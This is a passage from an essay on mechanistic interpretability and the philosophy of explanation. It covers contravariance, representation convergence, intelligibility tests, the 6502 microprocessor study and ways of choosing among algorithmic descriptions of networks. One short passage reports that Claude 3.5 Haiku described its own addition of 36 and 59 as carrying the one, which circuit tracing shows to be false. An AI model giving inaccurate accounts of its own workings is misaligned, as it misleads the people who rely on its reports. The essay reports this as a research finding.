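- Only one evolutionary path could have led to a solution.
- Several unrelated lineages arrive at similar solutions.
- Very different solutions were possible, but by accident only one ever arose.
- Very different solutions did arise.

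The task explains the result only in the first two cases. The third is easy to confuse with the first, because in both we see just one solution in nature. Researchers can't rerun evolution, but they can train many networks on the same task and see whether the feature keeps appearing.

Cao and Yamins also base an argument on how well deep networks predict the activity of neurons they were not trained to imitate. They compare this to the X-ray photographs that supported the double-helix model of DNA, since a very different molecule would have been unlikely to produce the same pattern of spots. The philosopher Colin Howson objected to arguments of this form on the grounds that a false theory may not be so unlikely to succeed. Cao and Yamins answer that success would be unlikely for a false theory in this case, because untrained networks, shallower networks and the wrong layers of trained networks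 all predicted the neurons' activity less well.

### Fewer solutions and more similar solutions

Their general claim, which they call the contravariance principle, is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions to a harder task are more likely to resemble each other. Many different networks can tell two geometric shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand categories. They therefore advise neuroscientists to begin with difficult, realistic tasks and avoid simplified ones, which allow spurious solutions.

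Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution of A also solves B. A therefore can't have more solutions than B, which is why they call the principle a tautology. But the definition can't rank most pairs of tasks, such as playing chess and recognising faces, because neither task includes the other. Even their own example fits only loosely, because a network that sorts photographs needn't have any output for a triangle.

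Having fewer solutions does not logically imply that they are more similar. Suppose we could place solutions on a line according to how they work. Task B has solutions at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, while task A has solutions only at 1 and 10. A is harder by the definition, but its two solutions are 9 apart, while two different solutions of B are about 3.7 apart on average. The definition guarantees only that A's two most different solutions are no further apart than B's.

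*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks trained on the same task with identical settings fell into a handful of types, but these types solved the task in qualitatively different ways.

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the principle on 3,400 networks. In one of their four tasks, each input channel carries occasional pulses of 1 or −1, and the network must keep reporting the latest pulse on every channel. They made the task harder by adding channels, which fits the definition well because a network that can handle four channels can also handle three.

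They compared networks by how their activity evolves over time, by their weights, and by how much their errors varied when a trial or delay lasted twice as long as in training. The table shows whether separately trained networks became more or less alike.

| Change | Activity over time | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
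| Training that reshapes internal features more | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty for complex weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

The first row supports the principle at the level of computation, which matters most for explanation, since networks with different weights can still compute in the same way. But the same factors affected the geometry of the networks' representations differently, so the result depends partly on what one compares.

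The result for larger networks is harder to reconcile with the principle. Cao and Yamins suggested that smaller networks would be more constrained because they have fewer possible solutions. Huang and colleagues found that larger networks were more alike in all three ways when they held constant how strongly training reshaped the features. Larger networks have more possible solutions, so the number of solutions can't be the main reason trained networks resemble one another.

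Training itself is another possible reason. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised each new one if a linear map could predict its activity from the earlier ones. The later networks still solved the tasks, but in unusual ways. Ordinary networks tend to store information in stable patterns of activity, whereas these stored it in patterns that continually changed. Some also did better under difficult conditions that they hadn't met in training. The tasks allowed these solutions, but ordinary training doesn't find them. So when a task seems to have forced a network to have some feature, the training method may be the actual cause.

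### A theorem about minimal networks

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, replace the informal principle with theorems. They measure a task's difficulty at a given layer by m, the smallest number of units whose non-linearity a solution must use there. Their first theorem concerns two networks that are linear re-descriptions of each other at two successive layers. If the earlier layer has d units and certain technical conditions hold, then

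share of units that match one-to-one ≥ m/d

If a layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80 of them, at least 80% must have an individual partner in the other network.

The proof for ReLU networks relies on the bend in ReLU at zero. Suppose one network computes z1 and z2, and the other computes the mixtures z1 + z2 and z1 − z2. Before ReLU, each pair is a linear transformation of the other. After ReLU, the first network's response bends where z1 or z2 crosses zero, and the second network's response bends where one of the mixtures does. A linear transformation can't move these bends, so if the next layers are also linear transformations of each other, the second network can't have mixed the units.

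Yamins and Nayebi's second theorem assumes a linear match only at the last layer compared. The earlier layers then match one-to-one, provided each layer is minimal, which roughly means it has no redundant units. Exceptions exist, but they would have zero probability if networks' parameters were spread evenly over all possible values. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that artificial networks and brains will probably inevitably be similar when they are minimal solutions to hard enough tasks.

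The conditions are hard to meet. Training doesn't spread parameters evenly, and nobody knows how close real networks or brains are to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the added units are useful, but they don't measure m. Thobani and colleagues got poor results from pairing individual units, but other studies that Yamins and Nayebi cite found unit-level matches clearly above chance. Real networks therefore seem to have some of the predicted similarity, but much less than the ideal.

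### Do stronger models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. This claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is broader than contravariance, which concerns systems that perform the same task.

Huh and colleagues drew much of their evidence from comparing neighbours in 1,024 captioned images. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. They found that better language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

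In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that model size alone can raise some similarity scores. Wider layers look more alike by chance, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions, repeated the procedure and used those scores as a baseline. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares all pairwise similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure based on shared neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to one another, but found little evidence that the overall geometry converges.

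*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions even the agreement about neighbours. With 1,024 items, two models may agree only because nothing closer is available. With millions, a vision model might match a car to one in the same pose, while a language model matches it to a caption about the same make. For one pair of models, the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million items, while agreement between two models of the same type stayed stable. The trend towards more agreement also levelled off in recent language models. Koepke and colleagues think image and text models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

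Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, responded to both critiques. In a larger collection, the ten nearest neighbours lie closer together, so the falling score is at least partly due to a stricter test. The correction for size can also remove too much when it applies to the best pair of layers. In one family of language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, but the trend kept its sign when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers. They regard convergence of the overall geometry as an open question.

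*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models come to share relations between items but not exact distances. Part of its evidence is agreement between models on the shortest network of links that connects all the items. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to the neighbour scores.

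The evidence is therefore good for broad shared categories but disputed for anything finer. Even full agreement about which items are similar wouldn't show that two models run the same algorithm, because they could produce the same similarities by different steps. Weak agreement between image and text models is also only weak evidence against contravariance, since these models learn different tasks. Yamins and Nayebi expect much closer agreement between models that share a task.

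Researchers report that networks that perform better at vision, hearing or language tasks tend to predict brain activity better. This might be only because better networks have a wider range of features to fit to the recordings, but that alone wouldn't explain why the order of the layers matches the order of the brain areas. Untrained networks also often predict brain activity well above chance, however, so some of the fit must come from the architecture rather than from training on the task.

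How similar a model appears to the brain also depends on the measure. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison in which three common similarity measures correlated with one another at only 0.64 to 0.73 across a large set of models. They suggest that duplicated units and uneven sampling of neurons may cause much of the disagreement. Until researchers correct for this, a stronger model may look more like a brain on one measure and less like one on another.

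## What makes an algorithm understandable to a person

### A network as its own explanation

A complete list of a network's weights and rules matches the network as closely as any algorithm could, because every network is isomorphic to itself. But the list would not help a person understand why the network behaves as it does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, make a similar point about a record of every calculation a network performs on a given input, which they call the straightforward explanation. It meets all four of their conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation, because it concerns the network itself, refers to real parts, follows causes step by step and makes testable predictions. They still judge it a poor explanation, mainly because it is as complicated as the network.

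Whether a person can understand an algorithm depends on both the length of its description and the vocabulary it uses. Reading the seven billion parameters of Alpaca at one number a second would take more than 220 years. But a short description can also be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. Similarly, the hand-built equality network reduces to one line, output = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b), which a person can calculate by hand. But someone unfamiliar with the task would probably not notice that the line checks whether two judgements of sameness agree, because nothing in it stands for "same".

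The right explanation also depends on its purpose. An engineer who wants to copy the network onto another computer needs the complete list, and the three-step algorithm would be useless. Someone who wants to know whether the network can handle unfamiliar shapes needs the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts a reader already has and on what the reader wants to do, since a rough attempt to steer a model requires less detail than a guarantee of its safety. Isomorphism is a relation between two structures and doesn't depend on a reader or a purpose, so it can't be enough to make an explanation intelligible.

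### Changing a circuit in one's head

Cao and Yamins require an explanatory model to describe the causal relations in its target and to be "intelligible in the sense of being cognitively manipulable". This means a person can imagine changing part of the model and work out what would happen.

A person can easily predict how changes to the induction circuit would affect its output. The earlier head marks each word with the word just before it, and the later head uses those marks to find the word to copy. If the earlier head instead marked each word with the word two places back, then in a text containing "Ms Amara Okafor", the circuit would predict "Okafor" after the next "Ms", skipping the first name. If we deleted the earlier head, the later head would find no marks and the copying would stop.

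The philosopher Henk de Regt proposed a more exact test. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. De Regt took the idea from the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and Richard Feynman held a similar view. De Regt and Dennis Dieks contrasted an intelligible theory with an oracle, which predicts everything correctly but gives nobody a sense of how the predictions come about. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) applies de Regt's test to models of the brain.

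We can see from the induction algorithm, without calculating anything, that the circuit should copy an invented name as well as a common one, and that it can't help with a name's first appearance. If two different names have followed "Ms", it should make both more likely, though we would have to calculate by how much. The circuit's weights have the same consequences, but a reader could discover them only by calculation.

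Whether an explanation passes De Regt's test depends on the reader. Someone who knows what a coset is can understand the account of modular addition from a sentence or two, while others need the clock example first. The test comes from physics, and *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) questions how well it carries over to neuroscience, which has many models but no fundamental theories. The paper notes that Kostić and Khalifa proposed a revised version in 2025. Chirimuuta applies De Regt's test directly to models, which seems reasonable for circuits too, because a reader uses a model in much the same way as a theory.

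Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, borrows de Regt's distinction between three things people call understanding: the feeling of having understood, the ability to use a theory, and a grasp of the phenomenon, which requires an adequate explanation of it. Someone who reads about the two heads may get the feeling at once. If they can answer the question about the altered head, they can also use the theory. But they understand why a particular language model repeats names only if the model actually works this way. If it works differently, they would have the same feeling and ability, but the theory would be false.

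Thompson treats understanding the phenomenon as the goal, and a theory's ease of use as one constraint on the search for it. This constraint shouldn't be too strict, because theories become easier to use as researchers develop new tools and concepts. The neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, whom Thompson discusses, are stricter. They think any meaningful understanding of a network must be compact enough for a person to absorb, as a textbook is. The two views are compatible because new concepts can let a textbook convey more, even though human memory still limits how much we can absorb.

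### The feeling of understanding and how to test it

The philosopher Carl Craver, quoted by Thompson, warns that the pleasure of understanding often feels the same as the pleasure of misunderstanding. J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that much of the feeling of understanding comes from overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, once we know an outcome, that we could have predicted it. A reader who sees a circuit diagram next to the behaviour it explains can easily overestimate how well they could have predicted that behaviour from the diagram.

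Another philosopher, Wesley Salmon, pointed out that people may also find a good explanation unsatisfying. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 illustrates both risks. The model's own explanation, that it carried the one, is satisfying but false. Circuit tracing gives a better-supported explanation involving two parallel paths, but it looks untidy.

What people can do with an explanation is therefore better evidence that they understand it than how they feel about it. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict what a model would do, with and without explanations from five methods. Only a few combinations of method and task clearly improved the predictions, and people's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped. None of the five methods described a circuit, so the result doesn't show whether circuits would help.

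Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, list three signs that someone grasps a phenomenon. The person can make rough predictions about it without exact calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it, and control it or at least describe how to. These signs suggest an experiment for the induction circuit. One group of readers would get the account of the two heads, a second would get only examples of the model's output, and a third would get an equally neat but false account. All three groups would then predict what the model does with new texts and what happens if someone deletes a head.

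The second group is necessary because people can learn a lot from examples alone. If the first group did no better, the account added nothing to their understanding, however accurate it was. The third group tests whether the account helps because it is true or only because it is neat. If its members did as well as the first group, either the questions were too easy or the details that made their account false don't matter for the purpose being tested.

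### A chip with nothing hidden

Interpretability researchers can measure and alter everything in a network, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) examined how much such access helps by applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip, traced its 3,510 transistors and their connections, and built a simulation that gives the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to start up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

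Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience's data analysis methods on a microprocessor because engineers know exactly how it works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. If the instruction is to add two numbers held in registers, which are small stores on the chip, an arithmetic unit adds them with a row of one-bit adders. These adders are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead anyone to this description.

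| Method | Result | What the known design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,560 removals stopped all three games, 1,565 had no effect, and some stopped only one game | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to brightness | The five shown as examples aren't directly related to brightness |
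| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products |
| Infer from timing which regions influence others | Registers influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall the accumulator doesn't influence the registers | The first finding is right and the second is wrong |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some patterns followed the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but finding them gives little insight into how the chip processes instructions |

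Removing a transistor can mislead researchers about what it does. If only Donkey Kong needed a certain carry as it started up, removing a transistor that handles this carry would stop only that game. A researcher might call that transistor the Donkey Kong transistor, although it performs only a small part of addition. Jonas and Kording point out that the removals would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, because a whole game mixes many operations.

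A deeper reason is that none of these methods proposes an algorithm. Jonas and Kording observe that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could guess it. For example, a person who understood binary arithmetic could look for an adder. Similarly, in distributed alignment search, the researcher supplies the algorithm and the search looks for its variables. Full access to the parts lets us test such a guess, but someone still has to supply the concepts behind it.

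Jonas and Kording used classic techniques and recorded only the start of each game, so their study doesn't show that better methods would fail. But the chip should be an easier case than most networks, because people designed it in modules they could name, and nothing in training pushes a network toward such modules.

### Does an explanation have to be true to give understanding?

Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists have gained accuracy at the cost of understanding. One of the main examples is the decoder, a program that turns signals from the brain's motor cortex into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. The population vector algorithm, from 1986, assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires as follows:

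firing rate = baseline + k × cos(intended direction − preferred direction)

The program adds up the preferred directions, weighting each by how far its neuron fires above or below the baseline. It also assumes that the preferred directions are evenly spread. Neuroscientists now think that both assumptions are false, yet the algorithm passes de Regt's test. If most of the neurons preferred left or right, for instance, we could see at once that the program would take a diagonal movement to be too close to horizontal. (In live use, the brain compensates for this type of bias.)

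Later decoders are more accurate. One from 2006 still relies on a linear relation but adds an expectation about the path of the movement. One from 2012 is a recurrent neural network, and nobody can tell by inspecting it how changing a parameter would affect its output. Chirimuuta argues that writing out its equations in full wouldn't help, because they are non-linear and have far more terms. This is the self-match argument applied to a scientific model.

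Chirimuuta concludes that understanding doesn't consist in knowing true explanations, because the simple but false algorithm provides more understanding than the accurate one that replaced it. A later book by Chirimuuta extends this idea to whole research frameworks. According to the review *Mazviita Chirimuuta, The Brain Abstracted*, the book treats these frameworks as different simplifying assumptions, none more realistic than the others.

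Crook and Kästner agree that simple models are easier to understand. But they say that understanding a model is different from using a model to understand something else, and that scientists mostly want the latter. In their toy example, a system's output depends on five factors. Bob's model adds two of them, which he can do perfectly. Alice's model covers all five, but she sometimes mixes up the multipliers and always leaves out the last factor. To put numbers on this, suppose that the output is

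0.8f₁ + 0.9f₂ + 0.7f₃ + 0.2f₄ + 0.1f₅

and that the factors are 1, 2, 5, 3 and 1. The true output is 6.8. Bob predicts 3, while Alice predicts 6.7, or 5.7 if she swaps the third and fourth multipliers. She understands her model less well than Bob understands his, but predicts the system better.

The example is weaker evidence than it seems. Alice calculates her answer, but de Regt's test is about what she can recognize without calculating. A person can also keep five factors in mind, but not the thousands in a large network. Crook and Kästner accept that it is an empirical question whether complex models deepen understanding.

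Their example from real research is more persuasive. Kozachkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks to hold items in memory. In some, recent activity temporarily changed the strength of connections. These networks' performance suffered less when they lost connections, and their activity was more like that of a primate's prefrontal cortex. Researchers learned something about memory from this comparison without knowing what each unit did. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) similarly recommends using large predictive models to inform interpretable ones, not replace them.

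Interpretability researchers can't leave the network opaque in this way, because the network is what they want to understand. For them, the algorithm takes the place of the scientific model. The distinction still helps, because an algorithm that is harder to understand may give a better grasp of the network. For example, the coset reading of the permutation networks is easier to follow than the reading with sets of points, but only the second could guarantee any accuracy.

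Chirimuuta is right that a false account can help people understand, as the population vector algorithm does. Its users know which assumptions are false and in which direction they bias the result. The account that Claude adds by carrying is more misleading. It gives the correct answer of 95 for 36 + 59, but it would lead a reader to expect the wrong mistakes and to search for a carry step that the traced paths don't contain. An account can therefore simplify a good deal, as long as it is right about the changes its reader wants to predict.

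### Are there explanations inside networks already?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect accounts that are both true and intelligible. According to their Explanatory View Hypothesis, neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They argue that a network that handles new inputs correctly must have picked up regularities in its training data, and regularities allow shorter descriptions. For example, a pendulum's equation and starting conditions can replace a long list of its positions. A network that generalises therefore has internal structure that compresses information about the world, and a good explanation of the network should expose this structure.

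They use the term "ur-explanation" for the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of its learned structure, and hold that it is unique. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, so matching the network's outputs is not enough.

This definition also has the problem of unrestricted maps. To compare "the first pair matches" with the activations of sixteen neurons, someone has to choose an alignment map. If any map is allowed, rival algorithms will all count as faithful.

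A compressed description of a network may still be too large for a person to understand. A description of Alpaca with a thousandth as many numbers as the model has parameters would still contain seven million numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this problem with a separate conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which says that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this conjecture is true.

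### Virtues of a good explanation

For choosing among explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a list of explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy, precision and consistency are on the list, as is an appeal to general laws. They consider three others the most important:

- Simplicity, which has several competing formal measures.
- Fruitfulness, which means success with data that nobody had when they devised the explanation.
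- Being hard to vary, which means that small changes would spoil the explanation.

The physicist David Deutsch illustrated the last of these with the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. We could replace either character and still predict one winter a year. But the tilt of the Earth's axis is hard to replace, because it also explains why Australia has winter during the Greek summer.

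The three-step algorithm is hard to vary in the same way. If its last step checked whether at least one pair matches, instead of whether B1 equals B2, 12 of its 16 answers for black and white discs would be wrong. A map that looks up answers in a table is easy to vary, because if an intervention gave an unexpected result, we would only need to change one row.

Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation ties observations together:

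co-explanation = log [P(all observations) / (P(observation 1) × P(observation 2) × …)]

All the probabilities assume that the explanation is true. Under one explanation, a single circuit copies both names and phone numbers, and half of all models have it. The probability that a model copies names is then 1/2, and so is the probability that it copies both. Under a second explanation, separate circuits do the two jobs, and each occurs independently in half of all models, so the probability of both is 1/4. With logarithms to base 2, the first explanation scores log(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1, and the second scores 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that current work on circuits scores badly on this measure because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time, despite evidence that models reuse induction heads for many tasks.

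They also rate the straightforward explanation as unfruitful, since a record of one run can't be used to predict anything new. But the full list of weights and rules can be used to predict the network's output for every possible input, so the main objection to treating a network as its own explanation is still its complexity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi value simplicity as a sign that an explanation is true, but readers also need it to use the explanation at all. Thompson doubts that simplicity is a sign of truth, and quotes a comparison between a fixed preference for simplicity and a broken thermometer that always reads zero. If a network works in a complicated way, the simplest account of it will be wrong, though it may be the only one people can use. Researchers can test whether a simple account is true by experimenting on the network, but they have to test it with readers to find out whether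 it is usable.

### What would count against the hypothesis

One network without a neat algorithm wouldn't refute the Explanatory View Hypothesis, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models sometimes memorise answers or use bags of faulty heuristics. The hypothesis would become doubtful if capable models normally worked this way, so that no description much shorter than their weights could predict how they handle new inputs. The evidence on arithmetic is mixed, since some apparent heuristics in language models turned out to be parts of orderly cycles.

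The claim that each network has a single underlying explanation would be false if incompatible explanations passed every reasonable test. The six conflicting interpretations of one XOR circuit nearly meet this condition, although a three-valued variable would have reconciled some of them.

Explanatory Optimism is harder to refute, because failing to find an intelligible explanation doesn't prove that none exists. It could count against the conjecture if trained people given a faithful explanation regularly predicted a network's behavior no better than people who had only seen examples. Even then, a defender could say that these people needed more time or a better explanation. The conjecture would be testable if it set a limit, for instance that a specialist could learn the explanation from one textbook in a year.

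## Standards for choosing among matches

A network can match several algorithms, and the most accurate description of it may be one that nobody can use. Researchers and philosophers have proposed standards for choosing among the matches. Some restrict the map between the network and the algorithm or test its predictions, while others depend on the explanation's length or intended use. These standards can lead to different choices even for a network with thirteen variables.

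### Four descriptions of one network

The hand-built equality network is a good test case because we can check every claim about it on paper. It also works for more than black and white discs, since its first hidden layer only measures how much the two items in each pair differ. If we number ten shapes from 0 to 9 and feed in the numbers, the network gives the right answer for all 10,000 inputs.

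Here are four descriptions that give the network's answer for every arrangement of discs:

- A lookup table lists the 16 inputs with their answers. It has no internal variables.
- The three-step algorithm judges each pair (B1 and B2) and then compares the judgements (C).
- The rewired circuit judges the first pair (D1), works out the final answer separately from all four items (D2), and copies D2 to the output.
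- The network's own equations consist of its 36 weights and the ReLU rule.

The rewired circuit appeared earlier as a system that the algorithm might explain. Here it is a rival explanation of the hand-built network.

### Linear maps

Under one standard, a match counts only if a linear map, such as a rotation, can find the algorithm's variables in the network. This rules out the maps that make any algorithm match any network by storing the answers. The main argument for the standard is that later parts of the network can easily use information stored linearly. Each unit starts by taking a weighted sum of the layer before it, so it can read anything stored along a direction in one step. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore regard linear decodability as a decent guide to what a later part of a system can easily read. If only a ten-layer network can extract a variable, the next layer probably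 can't, and the map may be computing something that the original network never computes.

A good deal of what models represent can be read with linear maps, though perhaps not everything. Researchers have used linear maps to locate variables for sentiment, factual recall, grammar and game positions, but this is weaker support than it seems, because most of these studies assumed linear maps from the start. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) offer some further evidence, a preliminary result in *Circuits Updates*. Their J++ lens reads out the concepts that a language model represents at its intermediate layers. They build it by sorting a layer's activations into clusters, estimating a separate linear map for each cluster, and combining these maps in a way that mostly discards the noisy ones. The lens is still one linear map per layer, yet it recovers intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more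 reliably than two earlier lenses.

The recurrent networks that store position as magnitude are one clear exception to linear representation. A model trained on moves in the board game Othello seemed to be another, because researchers at first found only a non-linear representation of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a linear one by asking whether each square held the current player's piece or the opponent's, rather than a black or white piece. A linear map may therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable.

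Other variables are linear but need more than one direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues found such features in pretrained language models, including a circle that represents the days of the week. A search for a single direction will find only part of a feature like this. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues warn in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that probes trained on different data may then pick out different directions, each valid but incomplete.

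Even where linear maps work well, they can allow competing matches. Let h1 and h2 be the first two units of the hand-built network. Later layers use only their sum, which is the distance between the first two items. But h1 − h2 also shows whether the items are the same, because it is zero only when they are. We can match the algorithm's B1 with both units together, or rotate by 45 degrees and match the circuit's D1 with h1 − h2 alone. The table uses the same base and source as before.

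| Run | h1, h2 | Sum | Difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 | no |
| Source: 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Base, with both units from the source | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Base, with only the difference from the source | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | no |

In the third row, the answer changes, as the algorithm predicts for B1. In the last row, it stays the same, as the circuit predicts, because nothing in the circuit depends on D1. If we also match D2 with the second hidden layer, the circuit agrees with the network under every interchange intervention, as the algorithm does. Both descriptions are correct because the network contains two judgements on the first pair, only one of which it uses.

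### Predicting new inputs

A match found on some inputs should also predict what the network does on others. This standard counts against lookup tables and against maps that have memorised their training examples.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive test in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five tasks for which earlier work had proposed at least a partial algorithm, and used distributed alignment search to locate the algorithm's variables on ordinary inputs. They then changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't matter, such as switching the currency of a price, and tried to predict which of the model's answers would be right.

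In their best method, the researchers run the model on a new question and copy the part of its activations that should hold the algorithm's variable. They insert this part into runs on old questions that the model got right. If the model then gives the answers that the algorithm predicts, the new question has probably produced a proper value for the variable, so they predict that the model will answer the new question correctly.

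They compared this with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The confidence column gives the best score from several versions of that measure.

| Task | Change to the inputs | Transplant | Confidence | Probe |
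|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | Different currency | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Who received the object? | Names from another language | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Recall a fact | Different worked examples in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Distracting text added | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

The transplant method did best in eight of ten such tests and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. With the new currency, it scored 0.86 when the researchers extracted the answer from the model's output, but only 0.62 when they compared the first few tokens. On unaltered exam questions, the model's confidence was a slightly better guide than the transplant. Huang and colleagues point out that questions on law and algebra share little except their multiple-choice format, so the proposed algorithm leaves out most of what the model has to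 do.

They also compared these scores with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Variables with a higher IIA better predicted whether the model would answer correctly, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA but predicted poorly on altered inputs, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. The researchers suggest using predictive success to choose between two locations with a similar IIA.

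This standard is why Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer variables native to the way a system works. When a price has an unfamiliar currency sign, the system itself has to turn the price into the right value of the variable. An interpreter who fitted a contrived map to old activations has no reason to expect the map to give the right values for new ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard suspect that the right restriction on maps will differ between brains and artificial networks, and perhaps between tasks.

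The argument is plausible, and it fits the follow-up experiment with Pythia, in which a flexible map on a random network failed when the names were new. But the currency and exam tests used only linear maps, so they don't show that contrived maps would have done worse. "Native" also needs a definition that doesn't depend on success in prediction, because otherwise calling variables native doesn't explain that success.

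A failed prediction doesn't always mean the explanation was wrong about the original inputs. Suppose we give the hand-built network the items 0, 1, 0 and 200. Both pairs differ, so the answer should be yes. The distances are 1 and 200, so the output is 199 − 0.99 − 198 = 0.01, which means no. The network makes this mistake whenever both pairs differ and one distance is more than 199 times the other. We can predict this error from the network's equations but not from the three-step algorithm. It would be strange to reject the algorithm for that reason, since it is right about all ten shapes, but whoever offers it then has to state the range of inputs over which it holds.

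### Short descriptions

Simplicity is one of the explanatory virtues, and Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to make it measurable. They start from the principle of minimum description length, which statisticians use to choose between models of data. In slightly simplified notation:

L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation)

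L is a length in bits. The first term on the right is the explanation's complexity, and the second is the number of bits needed to correct the explanation until it reproduces the network's behaviour. They call the second term faithfulness, although a larger value means a less faithful explanation.

The network that treats a hexagon and a heptagon as the same shape shows how the terms trade off. The simple three-step algorithm gets 200 of the 10,000 answers wrong, and a list of which 200 would take about 1,400 bits. The patched algorithm needs no list, and the patch adds only about seven bits, enough to name one of 45 pairs of shapes and specify which judgement it affects. By this formula, the patched algorithm is clearly better.

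Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on unfaithfulness and look for the least complex explanation within it, rather than minimising the sum, because researchers know a network exactly and have no noise to allow for. Someone who tolerates errors on 2% of inputs could then choose the unpatched algorithm. Gauderis and colleagues also require the description of each part to be detailed enough to reconstruct what that part does, within a tolerance. Without this requirement, "this layer computes a mathematical function" would rank above most descriptions because it is short and always true.

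The complexity of an explanation depends on who reads it, so they replace it with an upper bound:

complexity ≤ wiring + parts + interpretation

The first two terms count the bits needed to describe how the parts connect and what each part computes. The third counts the bits needed to relate the parts to concepts the reader has. Splitting a large part into smaller ones makes each part simpler but lengthens the description of how they connect. It can also produce parts that are mathematically simple but that no one can interpret. By this measure, a rewritten description is an improvement only if it saves at least as many bits on connections and parts as it adds to interpretation.

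Nobody knows how to measure the third term. Gauderis and colleagues show that every compression improves the explanation if we choose a code in which shorter descriptions are never harder to interpret, but the whole difficulty is then choosing such a code.

The equality task shows how much the code matters. Suppose we write every rule as a list of outputs and add the bits needed to specify which variables each rule uses. For two colours of disc, the lookup table takes 16 bits and the three-step algorithm takes 22, with 12 for its three rules and about 10 for the wiring. For ten shapes, the table grows to 10,000 bits and the algorithm to 214, because the algorithm needs two lists of 100 comparisons instead of one list of every input.

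At 32 bits per weight, the network's equations take 1,152 bits, regardless of the number of shapes. But the 36 weights have only four different values, so we can list those values once and use two bits per weight to identify its value. The total is then 200 bits, which is less than the algorithm takes for ten shapes. In a code with a short word for "equals", the algorithm would again be much shorter than the equations. People have such a word, which is a large part of why they find the algorithm easier to understand.

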